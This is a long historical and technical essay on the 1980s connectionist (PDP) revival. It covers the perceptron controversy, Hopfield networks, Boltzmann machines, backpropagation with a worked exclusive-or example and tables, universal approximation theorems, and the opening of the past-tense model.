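# Connectionism and the parallel distributed processing boom of the 1980s: why progress came fast and why it flattened

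## What connectionism was, and what rose and flattened

Connectionism is the view that networks of simple units can explain thinking, and that these networks store knowledge in the strengths of their connections. Its roots go back to work on nerve cells in the 1940s, but the form most people now associate with the word dates from the 1980s, when a small group of psychologists, physicists and computer scientists revived it under the name parallel distributed processing, or PDP. Within a few years they had new ways of training networks, a series of striking demonstrations and a large following. By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had moved to other methods, and in psychology connectionism was one school among several. Similar networks returned after 2006 and now dominate AI.

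### Units, weights and patterns

A unit is a simple calculating element, a rough analogue of a nerve cell. It holds one number, its activation. Each connection into it has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly the sending unit excites or inhibits it. The unit multiplies each incoming activation by the connection's weight and adds up the results, so unit *i* receives net*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼaⱼ*. Its activation is then *F*(net*ᵢ*), where *F* may be a threshold or a smooth S-shaped curve. Modellers usually arrange units in layers, with an input layer that takes in the problem and an output layer that gives the answer.

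McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986), in *The Appeal of PDP*, illustrated the idea with a network of eight units. Four units represent the look of an object and four its smell, and each look unit connects to each smell unit, which makes sixteen weights. Suppose the sight of a rose is the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) and its smell is (−1, −1, +1, +1). Each weight is a quarter of the product of the activations of the two units it connects, so the first smell unit has the weights (−0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.25). When the look of the rose appears on the input units, that smell unit's total is −1, which is correct, and the other three totals are also correct. If one look unit fails and contributes 0, the smell pattern becomes (−0.75, −0.75, +0.75, +0.75), which is weaker but has every sign correct. Connectionists call this graceful degradation, and they emphasized it because brains also tend to get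 worse gradually when damaged.

The same sixteen weights can also store a grilled steak, whose look and smell are both represented by the pattern (−1, +1, −1, +1). The same recipe gives the steak's weights, which are added to those for the rose. The first smell unit now has the weights (0, 0, +0.5, −0.5), and the network still produces the right smell for both objects, though no weight is reserved for either one. This works perfectly here because the two look patterns are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding elements sum to zero. Overlapping patterns interfere with each other. Nobody has to set the weights by hand, because a simple learning rule that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb can do it. Whenever look and smell occur together, the rule changes each weight a little in proportion to the product of the activations at its two ends.

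The rose and the steak are examples of distributed representation. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, defined this as a scheme in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. A local representation instead uses one unit for each item. They valued distributed representation most because it generalises without extra machinery. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. This changes the weights on the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network will now tend to predict that gorillas like onions too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, the changes to the shared "ape" part largely cancel, and the liking for onions stays attached to whatever is peculiar to chimpanzees.

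Networks with only an input and an output layer cannot compute some functions. One is exclusive-or, in which the output unit should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit fires when its total input exceeds a threshold θ. Either input alone must fire it, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed θ, and it must stay off when both inputs are off, so θ cannot be below zero. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ also exceeds θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Adding one hidden unit, meaning a unit that is neither input nor output, solves the problem if it comes on only when both inputs are on and has a strong negative weight to the output. The task specifies the correct values for the output units but not for the hidden units, so what the hidden units represent has to be learned in training. Backpropagation, the solution that made the PDP group famous, uses the chain rule to calculate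 how each weight affects the error.

Symbolic AI, by contrast, explains or builds intelligence as the rule-governed manipulation of explicit symbols. On this classical view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a mind resembles a digital computer that produces strings of symbols one after another as its program instructs. A symbolic program would keep an entry for the rose at some address in memory and look it up. The rose network keeps only the weights that can re-create the pattern, which exists nowhere while it is inactive. McClelland and colleagues therefore wanted learning to produce connection strengths that would let a network "act as though it knew the rules", whereas most computational work on learning at the time aimed to formulate explicit rules.

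Connectionists disagreed about how far their approach should replace symbols. Hinton and colleagues thought it more fruitful to treat distributed representations as a way of implementing the symbolic schemes of cognitive psychology, with some useful added properties, than as a rival to them. More radical connectionists thought symbolic processing was a bad guess about the mind and wanted to abandon it. The difference matters in judging the movement because the radicals had set themselves a much harder task.

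### The perceptron and the book of 1969

The PDP revival was the second wave of neural network research. In the first, Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell developed the perceptron, a network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting a single layer of weights. His learning rule would find the right weights for any task such a network could perform. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work, and a 1958 press release made it famous.

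In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks cannot do. Two of the tasks they analyzed became well known. Parity means telling whether an odd number of inputs is on, and exclusive-or is its smallest example. Connectedness means telling whether a figure is all in one piece. Their results applied to networks with one trainable layer. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to more layers would prove sterile, and they allowed that someone might yet find a powerful learning theorem.

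According to many later accounts, this book ended the first wave. The Open University, for instance, repeats the common view that the book cut off the generous funding of perceptrons. Minsky recalled in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those".

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and the dates in his *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) do not fit that story. Two of the three main groups had left the field before the book came out. Bernard Widrow at Stanford ran into trouble with his neural network machines in the mid-1960s and turned to adaptive signal processing for antennas and telephone systems, where he did well. A group at the research institute SRI lost its funding for a network called Minos in 1966 and moved to robotics as part of symbolic AI. Rosenblatt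 carried on, but he was already short of money. Marvin Denicoff, who handled such grants at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran he knew for a fact that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funds "well before" the book. Denicoff's office gave grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Growth in American science funding had also slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 required military research to show direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

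Hardware also put networks at a disadvantage. The early machines were largely analogue, and by about 1965 digital computers had become the better buy for most customers. Symbolic AI had developed alongside the digital computer. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt in the early years, doubted that a bigger perceptron would have achieved anything with the components of the time.

The book was still important, and Olazaran himself calls it the "last push". He also notes that many of its arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so Minsky and Papert's criticism may have done damage before it was published. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on networks through those years, remembered the hostility as real and its effect as chilling. Nobody in either camp knew a good way to train a network with hidden units. In a later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons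 Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argued that the rise and legitimation of symbolic AI turned a debatable result about one kind of network into a verdict on all of them. He writes from a school of sociology which holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute. One can reject that view and still accept his chronology, in which a stubborn technical problem, scarce money, unsuitable machines and a thriving rival had all weakened the field before 1969. Papert (1988) described the standard history as a romantic story with "fairytale resonances" in which he had been given a role, but by then networks were back in fashion and he had a reason to play down the book.

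### From the quiet 1970s to deep learning

A few scattered researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, mostly outside AI. Olazaran lists Teuvo Kohonen, David Willshaw and Christoph von der Malsburg in Europe, Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, among others. Much of their work concerned associative memory and how the brain is wired.

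In 1979 Anderson and Geoffrey Hinton brought some of these people together at La Jolla, in San Diego. "People were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it," Anderson said later. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others formed the PDP group at the University of California, San Diego, in 1981, and small meetings followed about once a year until 1984. Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist who attended them, thought the movement took shape more at these meetings than at La Jolla, and compared the circle to a revolutionary cell.

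The physicist John Hopfield published a paper in 1982 that treated memories as the stable states of a network and analysed them with the mathematics of statistical physics. After that, a number of physicists began to enter the field. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland published the two volumes of *Parallel distributed processing*, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation in *Nature*. Conferences, societies and journals devoted to neural networks multiplied over the next three or four years.

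The trouble that followed was partly one of scale. Thomas and McClelland write in *Connectionist Models of Cognition* that, for many years, backpropagation networks did not seem able to grow from simplified problems to real ones such as vision or natural language. Researchers could describe networks powerful enough for these problems but could not train them with the tools they had. In the mid-to-late 1990s, many in machine learning preferred competing methods such as the support vector machine, a classifier whose training problem has a single best solution.

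Connectionism's return is usually dated to 2006 or 2012. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way of training deep networks, those with many layers, one layer at a time. In 2012 Hinton and his students showed how well such a network could classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. McClelland points out in *From Brain to Machine* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that they had computers many orders of magnitude more powerful than Rumelhart's. McClelland helped to lead the PDP group and also co-wrote the account of scaling. His view is an informed insider's, and it favours the reading that the idea was sound but the means to make it work came later.

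### Five meanings of progress

Whether connectionism "stopped progressing" in the 1990s depends on the measure. The plainest is performance on tasks, such as the share of words a network pronounces correctly or of handwritten digits it misreads. Another is influence in psychology, where a model can change how psychologists think about memory or reading without being useful to engineers. Other measures are whether machine learning specialists consider networks worth their time, the number of publications and of people writing them, and the amount of money in the field.

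These measures did not move together. In the 1970s network research was close to its lowest point within American AI, yet in Britain, James Lighthill's official 1973 review of AI gave brain modelling as much attention as symbolic work. During the boom of the late 1980s the research community grew from 200 people to 1,200 by one count, while DARPA approved 33 million dollars for a programme proposed at 390 million. In the 1990s networks lost ground in machine learning, but psychologists kept building connectionist models. More than 25 years after the PDP volumes appeared, Rogers and McClelland could still trace many current controversies in cognitive science back to them.

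A plateau is therefore a period in which a stated measure stops rising or rises much more slowly. No single kind of evidence covers all five. Test results are evidence of performance but not of reputation. Publication counts depend on fashion as well as discovery, and a grant may reflect a defence budget more than the merits of a method. Recollections can reveal motives that counts don't capture, but people adjust them to fit how things turned out, as Minsky's and Papert's changing accounts of their own book suggest.

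Six candidate causes could explain both the rise and the flattening:

- Learning rules. Backpropagation made hidden units trainable, and the same method may have failed once networks became deep or had to remember over long stretches of time.
- Computing power, which Thomas and McClelland put at perhaps a million times greater by the deep-learning era than in the early 1990s. If this was the main limit, old designs should do much better on later machines.
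- Data. Early training sets were small, and a network can only generalise from the examples it has seen.
- Theory, including both the mathematics of what networks can learn and the philosophical argument that they could not explain the structure of thought.
- Rival methods, which may have drawn researchers away because they worked better on the problems of the day, or only because they were easier to analyse and use.
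- Social and funding dynamics. Denicoff held that any funding programme yields 80 or 90 per cent of its progress within a few years, after which "the hill climbing is very steep and very slow". If he was right, some flattening would have come whatever the state of the algorithms.

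## The learning rules that opened the field

In the early 1980s many AI researchers believed that there was no general way to train networks with hidden units. When such a network gives a wrong answer, any of its weights may be at fault, and nothing in the task shows which. This is the credit-assignment problem. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, blamed it for the demise of the perceptron and described the search for a solution as a long history of failure. They had found a solution, but it was very slow. Backpropagation, which was much faster, became widely known the following year. Ackley and his colleagues took much of their mathematics from a slightly earlier network that had no hidden units.

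### Hopfield's network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether many simple neurons might together compute something useful, much as many atoms can together form a magnet. He had in mind a memory that recalls a whole item from part of it. In his example, the memory should retrieve the full reference to a physics article from one author's name and the year, ideally even if the name is misspelt.

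Each unit in his network is either on (1) or off (0), and any two units may have a connection. In the basic case the weights are symmetric, so the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* equals the weight from *j* to *i*. The units update one at a time, in random order. A unit switches on if its total input is positive and off if it is negative. Hopfield gave every overall state of the network an energy:

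*E* = −½ Σ*ᵢ*≠*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ*

The sum counts each pair of units twice, so the energy is just minus the total of the weights between units that are both on. If unit *i* changes its activation by Δ*aᵢ*, the energy changes by

Δ*E* = −Δ*aᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼaⱼ*

The sum here is the total input to unit *i*. A unit switches on (Δ*aᵢ* = 1) only when this total is positive and off (Δ*aᵢ* = −1) only when it is negative, so every switch lowers the energy. Since the network has a finite number of states, it must end in one where no unit changes.

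These resting states are the network's memories. To store a pattern, Hopfield used a product rule like the one in the rose network. The rule counts a unit as +1 if it is on and −1 if it is off, then adds the product for each pair of units to the weight between them. Suppose three units are to store (1, 0, 1). The weight between units 1 and 3 is +1, and the other two weights are −1. If the network starts from the corrupted pattern (1, 1, 1), its energy is +1. Unit 2 receives −1 from each of its neighbours, a total of −2, so it switches off. The energy drops to −1, and the network has recovered the stored pattern.

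Several patterns can share the same weights, as the rose and the steak did, but they interfere with one another, and Hopfield estimated by how much. In a network of *N* units holding *n* random patterns, the pattern being recalled pushes each unit in the right direction with a strength of about *N*/2. The other patterns add noise, typically about √((*n* − 1)*N*/2). For 100 units and ten patterns, the push is 50 and the noise about 21, and the noise exceeds the push in roughly one unit in 110. Hopfield therefore expected 40 per cent of the stored patterns to survive without error, and his simulations gave about 60 per cent. With five patterns, recall was almost always exact. With fifteen, about half the patterns settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up in quite different states.

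Hopfield put the practical storage limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit, or 15 patterns for 100 units. The physicists Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky later calculated a limit of about 0.14 for very large networks. Beyond the limit, the network loses old memories as well as new ones, unless it has some way of forgetting.

Hopfield took the storage rule from earlier work on associative memory, and Shun-ichi Amari had proposed a similar network in 1972. Hopfield's energy function made the network mathematically equivalent to the Ising model, a standard description of magnetism. Physicists had spent years studying spin glasses, magnetic materials whose irregular internal forces give them many stable states. They could now apply the same mathematics to memory, which helps explain why they entered the field so quickly. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to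 AI* (2025) credits Hopfield with reviving the study of neural networks through this link to physics.

Hopfield's network did not solve the credit-assignment problem. A formula set the weights, and every unit's correct state was part of the pattern to be stored. Hopfield also assumed that the inputs arrived in a suitable code, and he wrote that in vision some earlier process should already have extracted the features. Hidden units were supposed to find those features.

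### The Boltzmann machine

Ackley and colleagues kept Hopfield's symmetric weights and his energy, and added hidden units and randomness. In their Boltzmann machine a unit switches on with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ*E*/*T*))

where Δ*E* is the amount by which switching the unit on would lower the energy. The number *T* acts like a temperature. At a high temperature each unit behaves almost like a tossed coin, and at a low one it nearly follows Hopfield's rule. Hopfield wanted his network to fall into the nearest low point, because that was the memory. The Boltzmann machine has to find the best interpretation of an input, so it must be able to climb out of poor low points. Starting hot and cooling slowly usually gets it to a good one, a procedure borrowed from the annealing of metals.

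If the network runs long enough at one temperature, it reaches thermal equilibrium. The probability of each overall state is then proportional to e^(−*E*/*T*), the Boltzmann distribution. Because the energy is a simple function of the weights, Ackley and his colleagues could work out how each weight affects the probability of each state, including the states of hidden units.

Training aims to make the freely running network produce patterns on its visible units as often as they occur in the training set. The remaining mismatch is

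*G* = Σ *P*(*V*) ln[*P*(*V*)/*P*′(*V*)]

where *P*(*V*) is how often pattern *V* occurs in training, *P*′(*V*) is how often the free network produces it, and the sum runs over all patterns. *G* is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The learning rule that reduces it has two phases. In the first, the experimenter fixes the visible units in a training pattern, lets the hidden units settle, and records how often each pair of units is on together. This gives *pᵢⱼ*. In the second, the whole network runs freely and the same count gives *p*′*ᵢⱼ*. Each weight then changes by

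Δ*wᵢⱼ* = ε(*pᵢⱼ* − *p*′*ᵢⱼ*)

where ε sets the size of the step. If two units are on together more often with the training data than without it, the weight between them goes up. If they are on together too often when the network runs freely, it goes down. The change depends only on the two units at the ends of the connection, yet it reduces a mismatch that belongs to the whole network. *Boltzmann Machines*, a later overview of the method, notes that this makes it unnecessary to pass error derivatives through the network explicitly.

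The authors tested the rule on small "encoder" problems. In the smallest, two groups of four visible units could communicate only through two hidden units. Exactly one unit was on in each group, so the hidden units had to develop a different on-off code for each of the four cases. The network succeeded in all 250 runs, taking a median of 110 learning cycles and at most 1,810. With eight cases and three hidden units, it found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs of 4,000 cycles each, and seven codes in the other four.

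Those cycles took a lot of computation. In the smallest problem, the network had to settle sixteen times per cycle, eight times with the visible units fixed and eight times without. Each settling took ten rounds of updates for the cooling and ten more to gather the counts. That makes 320 rounds for a single change of the weights, and about 35,000 rounds for the median run on a network of ten units. Shortening either step made things worse, because fast cooling stops the network before it reaches equilibrium and short counts are noisy. The rule also depends on the difference between two such counts, which may be small compared with the noise in each.

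Ackley and colleagues admitted that their algorithm for the Boltzmann machine was very slow, and hoped that parallel hardware would suit it. Hinton's *Deterministic Boltzmann Learning Performs Steepest Descent in Weight-Space* later analysed a version without random units that learned much faster. By then most people training hidden units used backpropagation. Still, Ackley and colleagues had used a proof and a few examples to refute the belief that no general learning rule was possible.

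### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation does not need randomness, symmetric weights or settling. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented it in four pages of *Nature*. Their chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, in the first PDP volume, gave a longer account.

A simple example is a network with inputs *xᵢ*, one layer of hidden units and one output unit. Each unit has a bias, an adjustable constant that it adds to its total input in place of a threshold. Hidden unit *j* has the total net*ⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* *wⱼᵢxᵢ* + *bⱼ* and the activation *hⱼ* = σ(net*ⱼ*). The output unit has the total *z* = Σ*ⱼ* *vⱼhⱼ* + *c* and the activation *y* = σ(*z*). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Its slope is σ(1 − σ).

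The smoothness is essential. A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on it and doesn't show which way the weight should move. With a smooth unit, every small change has some effect, and calculus gives its size.

If the correct output is *d*, the error is *L* = ½(*y* − *d*)². The chain rule, which multiplies the effects along a path of causes, gives the effect of the output unit's total on the error:

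δ = ∂*L*/∂*z* = (*y* − *d*) · *y*(1 − *y*)

The total *z* contains the term *vⱼhⱼ*, so the effect of the weight *vⱼ* is

∂*L*/∂*vⱼ* = δ*hⱼ*

For the same reason, the effect of the hidden activation *hⱼ* is δ*vⱼ*. Multiplying by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve gives its error signal, and multiplying that by the input gives the effect of each weight below it:

δ*ⱼ* = δ*vⱼ* · *hⱼ*(1 − *hⱼ*)

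∂*L*/∂*wⱼᵢ* = δ*ⱼxᵢ*

The formula for δ*ⱼ* solves the credit-assignment problem. A hidden unit's share of the error depends on the output unit's error signal multiplied by the weight connecting the two units. With several output units, the formula adds up these products. With more hidden layers, the same calculation repeats backward, one layer at a time. Each step back multiplies the signal by a slope of at most 0.25, which later caused trouble in deep networks. For a bias, the input is 1.

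Gradient descent then reduces the error by changing each weight slightly, by −ε times that weight's effect on the error, where ε is the learning rate.

Because of the order of its calculations, backpropagation finds the effect of every weight in one backward pass, which Rumelhart and his co-authors noted has the same computational complexity as the forward pass. One could also find each effect by changing the weight slightly and running the network again, but a network with 10,000 weights would then need 10,000 extra runs for every example.

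### Exclusive-or, worked through

Exclusive-or became the standard test of the method. *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) opens with McClelland and Rumelhart's remark that "one could almost write a book" about the process of solving it. A network for the problem could have two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, with small, arbitrary starting weights. For example, the first hidden unit might have weights of 0.3 and 0.2 from the two inputs and a bias of −0.1, and the second might have weights of −0.2 and 0.1 and a bias of 0.3. The output unit might have weights of 0.4 and −0.3 from the hidden units and a bias of 0.1.

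When both inputs are on, the correct output is 0. The first hidden unit has a total of 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4 and an activation of 0.599. The second has a total of 0.2 and an activation of 0.550. The output unit's total is 0.4 × 0.599 − 0.3 × 0.550 + 0.1 = 0.175, which gives an output of 0.544.

In the backward pass, the output unit's error signal is 0.544 × 0.544 × 0.456 = 0.135. The first hidden unit's signal is 0.135 × 0.4 × 0.599 × 0.401 = 0.013, and the second's is 0.135 × (−0.3) × 0.550 × 0.450 = −0.010. With a learning rate of 0.5, the nine weights and biases change as follows.

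| Connection | Before | Effect on error | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden 1 | 0.300 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
| Input 2 to hidden 1 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.194 |
| Bias of hidden 1 | −0.100 | 0.013 | −0.106 |
| Input 1 to hidden 2 | −0.200 | −0.010 | −0.195 |
| Input 2 to hidden 2 | 0.100 | −0.010 | 0.105 |
| Bias of hidden 2 | 0.300 | −0.010 | 0.305 |
| Hidden 1 to output | 0.400 | 0.081 | 0.360 |
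| Hidden 2 to output | −0.300 | 0.074 | −0.337 |
| Bias of output | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.033 |

With the new weights, the same inputs give an output of 0.515, a little closer to 0. The change also lowers the output when only one input is on, where the correct answer is 1, so training on those patterns has to raise it again. Training repeats the four patterns until the hidden units respond differently enough for the network to get all four right.

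A network can solve the XOR problem with two hidden units, one that detects whether at least one input is on and another that detects whether both are. In one solution, each hidden unit has a weight of 10 from each input, and the biases are −5 for the first unit and −15 for the second. The output unit has a weight of 10 from the first hidden unit, a weight of −10 from the second, and a bias of −5.

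| Inputs | Hidden 1 | Hidden 2 | Output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.992 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.992 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 |

The starting weights must differ between the two hidden units. If they are identical, both units have the same activation for every pattern and receive the same error signal, so their weights change by the same amounts and stay identical. The pair then behaves like one hidden unit, and the output either only rises or only falls as a single weighted sum of the inputs increases. Such a network can do no more than one without a hidden layer, so it cannot learn exclusive-or. Small random starting weights prevent this. In one of their *Nature* experiments, Rumelhart and his colleagues drew them from between −0.3 and 0.3.

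### What the 1986 papers showed

The *Nature* paper contains two demonstrations. In the first, a network with six inputs had to detect whether a pattern of ons and offs was symmetrical about its centre. No single input carries evidence about symmetry, so the network needs hidden units. After 1,425 passes through all 64 patterns, it solved the problem with only two hidden units. In each one, the weights from mirror-image inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled out and left both units off. The weights on each side of the centre were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each half-pattern a different total that only its mirror image could cancel. The researchers had not thought of this solution before the network found it.

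The other demonstration used two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to switch on the unit for the right person. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not show anyone's nationality or generation. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 possible facts, one unit in the first hidden layer mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another represented the generation, and a third represented the branch of the family. Most of the other units in that layer ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian counterpart had very similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

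The network also gave correct answers for the four facts it had not seen. With 24 people to choose from, four right answers are unlikely to be luck. But four test cases are very few, and the paper does not report how the authors chose them or how often training succeeded from other random starts. The demonstration is better evidence that gradient descent can produce meaningful hidden units than that it generalises reliably.

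In the longer chapter, Rumelhart and his co-authors addressed the best-known objection to gradient descent, that it may get stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small step makes the error worse although better solutions exist elsewhere. They had trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and only two runs got stuck. Both used networks with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output, as in the example above. One stuck network gave the right output for two patterns and 0.5 for the other two, and after 6,587 presentations of each pattern, more training only made the weights larger. A variant with one hidden unit and direct connections reached a solution in 558 passes.

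Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that extra hidden units sped up learning. The average number of presentations needed to learn exclusive-or fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. The authors suggested that additional connections create paths around the barriers. They did find one problem, adding two-digit binary numbers, on which the smallest possible network reliably got stuck.

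All of this experience came from small problems, and the authors presented it that way. They wrote that they had no definitive answers about local minima or training time, only simulations that made them optimistic. The *Nature* paper also states that the procedure in its current form is "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

### Earlier discoveries, and why the method took hold in 1986

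Several people had already found backpropagation. The online essay *backstory of backpropagation* traces its mathematics to control theorists of the 1950s, who worked backwards in time to find how an early adjustment to a rocket or vehicle affects the final result. Seppo Linnainmaa described an efficient way to calculate the derivatives that measure such effects in his Finnish master's thesis of 1970. He was studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations and did not apply the method to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it in 1971 or 1972, included it in his doctoral thesis of 1974, and then struggled to publish it until about 1982. According to the essay, Rumelhart rediscovered it that year.

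David Parker independently derived a similar rule, which he called "learning-logic", and Yann LeCun published a related scheme in French-language conference proceedings in 1985. Rumelhart and his co-authors credited both men in 1986. They did not mention Linnainmaa or Werbos, whose work they seem not to have known, but Hinton cited Werbos's thesis alongside his own work in his later paper on deterministic Boltzmann learning. The 1986 papers were not the first to describe the method, but there is a strong case that they are why people used it.

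Computing power may help explain why that did not happen in 1974, though the demonstrations themselves were small. By a rough count from the sizes of the networks, the mirror-symmetry run took about ten million arithmetic operations and the family-tree run several hundred million. A large computer of 1974 could have done the first within minutes and the second in perhaps an hour. But it would have been expensive to let a student train hundreds of networks to see what happened. Those trials mattered because the objection about local minima had no mathematical answer, and only repeated trials could show that gradient descent usually worked. Cheap computing probably did more for the boom by allowing those trials than by making any single run possible.

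*Backstory of backpropagation* calls it puzzling that nobody in the first wave found the method, and lists bad luck first among its guesses at the reason. A more informative guess is that researchers thought of neurons as all-or-nothing devices and of networks as a way to build logical functions, so they used threshold units, which have no useful slope. Rosenblatt came close in 1962 when he described a "back-propagating error-correction procedure", but with threshold units he had to invent rules of thumb for the hidden layer, and the result was unstable.

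The audience had changed too. In 1974, network research was near its low point in American AI, so a training method in a doctoral thesis had few likely readers. By 1986 Hopfield had drawn in physicists, Ackley and his colleagues had shown that hidden units could learn, and the PDP group had a set of psychological problems that needed a method. The 1986 backpropagation paper also showed what the hidden units had learned. A psychologist would have learned little from a derivation of the gradient, but a unit that had come to represent generations without being given that information was a striking result. The effect of these changes can't be measured precisely, but they fit the dates better than the idea that the mathematics was new in 1986.

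### What networks can represent, and what training can find

In 1989 several mathematicians proved that one hidden layer is enough to represent practically any function. George Cybenko considered networks with a smooth S-shaped hidden unit and a plain weighted sum at the output:

*g*(*x*) = Σ*ⱼ* *vⱼ*σ(Σ*ᵢ* *wⱼᵢxᵢ* + *bⱼ*)

He proved that for any continuous function *f* with inputs between 0 and 1, and any margin of error, however small, a network with enough hidden units and the right weights can keep *g*(*x*) within that margin of *f*(*x*) for every input. The number of hidden units needed is always finite. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar result for a wider class of functions and of hidden units, including units whose output jumps from one value to another. Mathematicians call these universal approximation theorems.

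The theorems addressed a worry left over from *Perceptrons*, that networks might be unable in principle to represent important tasks, but networks could still fail in practice. Hornik and his colleagues concluded that such failures must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a definite relation between inputs and outputs.

The theorem does not limit the size of the network, so a suitable one may be impossibly large. One can solve any problem with on–off inputs by giving the network a separate hidden unit for each input pattern that should produce a 1. For parity with twenty inputs, half of the 1,048,576 patterns should produce a 1, so the network would need 524,288 hidden units. In the PDP chapter, Rumelhart and his colleagues found that training produces a much better design for parity, in which the hidden units count how many inputs are on or how many are off.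 With this design, twenty hidden units would be enough for twenty inputs.

The existence of good weights also doesn't mean that training will find them. Weights that solve exclusive-or with two hidden units exist, as the table above shows, but gradient descent twice failed to find them. Before the theorems appeared, Rumelhart and his co-authors credited Minsky and Papert with pointing out that enough hidden units can support any mapping from on–off inputs to outputs, and said that a rule for finding the weights had been missing.

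The theorems also assume that *f* is given, but a network is trained only on examples of it, and many functions agree on those examples but differ elsewhere. A network with a separate unit for each pattern could match every example perfectly and have no basis for generalizing to a new one. The theorems don't address how many examples a network needs or which of the possible functions it will learn.

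The boom was already well under way when these theorems were proved in 1989, so they could not have started it, though they may have reassured people who had joined it.

### One method for many problems

Comparing how people built networks before and after 1986 helps explain the sudden progress. Rumelhart and his colleagues listed three options for problems that needed hidden units. Researchers could let the units organise themselves without any target, with no guarantee that they would become useful for the task. They could use a Boltzmann machine, which learned slowly. Or they could decide in advance what the internal representation should be, as Rumelhart and McClelland did in their famous model of how children learn the English past tense. That model appears in the same set of volumes as this list and did not use backpropagation. Each new problem handled this way needed a new design from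 somebody who understood the problem well.

Backpropagation replaced much of that design with a general procedure. Researchers still had to choose the network's size and how to encode its inputs and outputs, and these choices mattered a good deal, but anyone with a set of examples could then run the same algorithm. The chapter "Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation" applied it to exclusive-or, parity, encoding, symmetry and addition, and other researchers soon tried it on very different tasks, such as reading text aloud. For two decades, researchers had accumulated problems without a practical way to train hidden units on them, and most of these problems became worth trying at about the same time.

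A backlog of untried problems would be expected to produce a burst of results even if the method did not improve at all after 1986. The early pace therefore depended on the size of the backlog as well as the strength of the algorithm, and was a poor guide to the pace on the remaining problems. Progress would also be expected to slow somewhat once researchers had tried the easier problems. They could not predict when that would happen or how good the networks would be by then, because in 1986 they had no mathematical estimate of how training time or the number of examples would grow with the difficulty of a task.

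## Simulations of language, reading and memory

Psychology supplied many of the problems in that backlog. By the mid-1980s psychologists had detailed records of the mistakes children make with verbs, the words adults hesitate over when reading aloud, and how much people forget of one list after learning another. Most theories of these findings were verbal descriptions or flow charts. A PDP model ran on a computer and produced errors that researchers could compare with people's. The best-known of these simulations had no hidden units, and critics spent the next decade detailing its flaws.

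### The past-tense model

Young English-speaking children usually get *went* and *came* right at first. Later they start saying *goed* and *comed*, sometimes in the same conversation as the correct forms, and take years to stop. Psychologists call this a U-shaped curve, because accuracy on irregular verbs falls and then recovers. During the middle period children can also inflect verbs they have never heard. Jean Berko showed in 1958 that children who had learned an invented verb, *rick*, tended to use *ricked* as its past tense. Adults don't say *goed* or *ricked* to children, so the standard explanation was that children unconsciously work out a rule, "add *-ed*", and apply it too widely.

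Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter of the second PDP volume, argued that a learner could behave according to the past-tense rule without storing it. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular cells fit a rule that is not stored in the wax. The cells get their shape from balls of wax pressing on one another.

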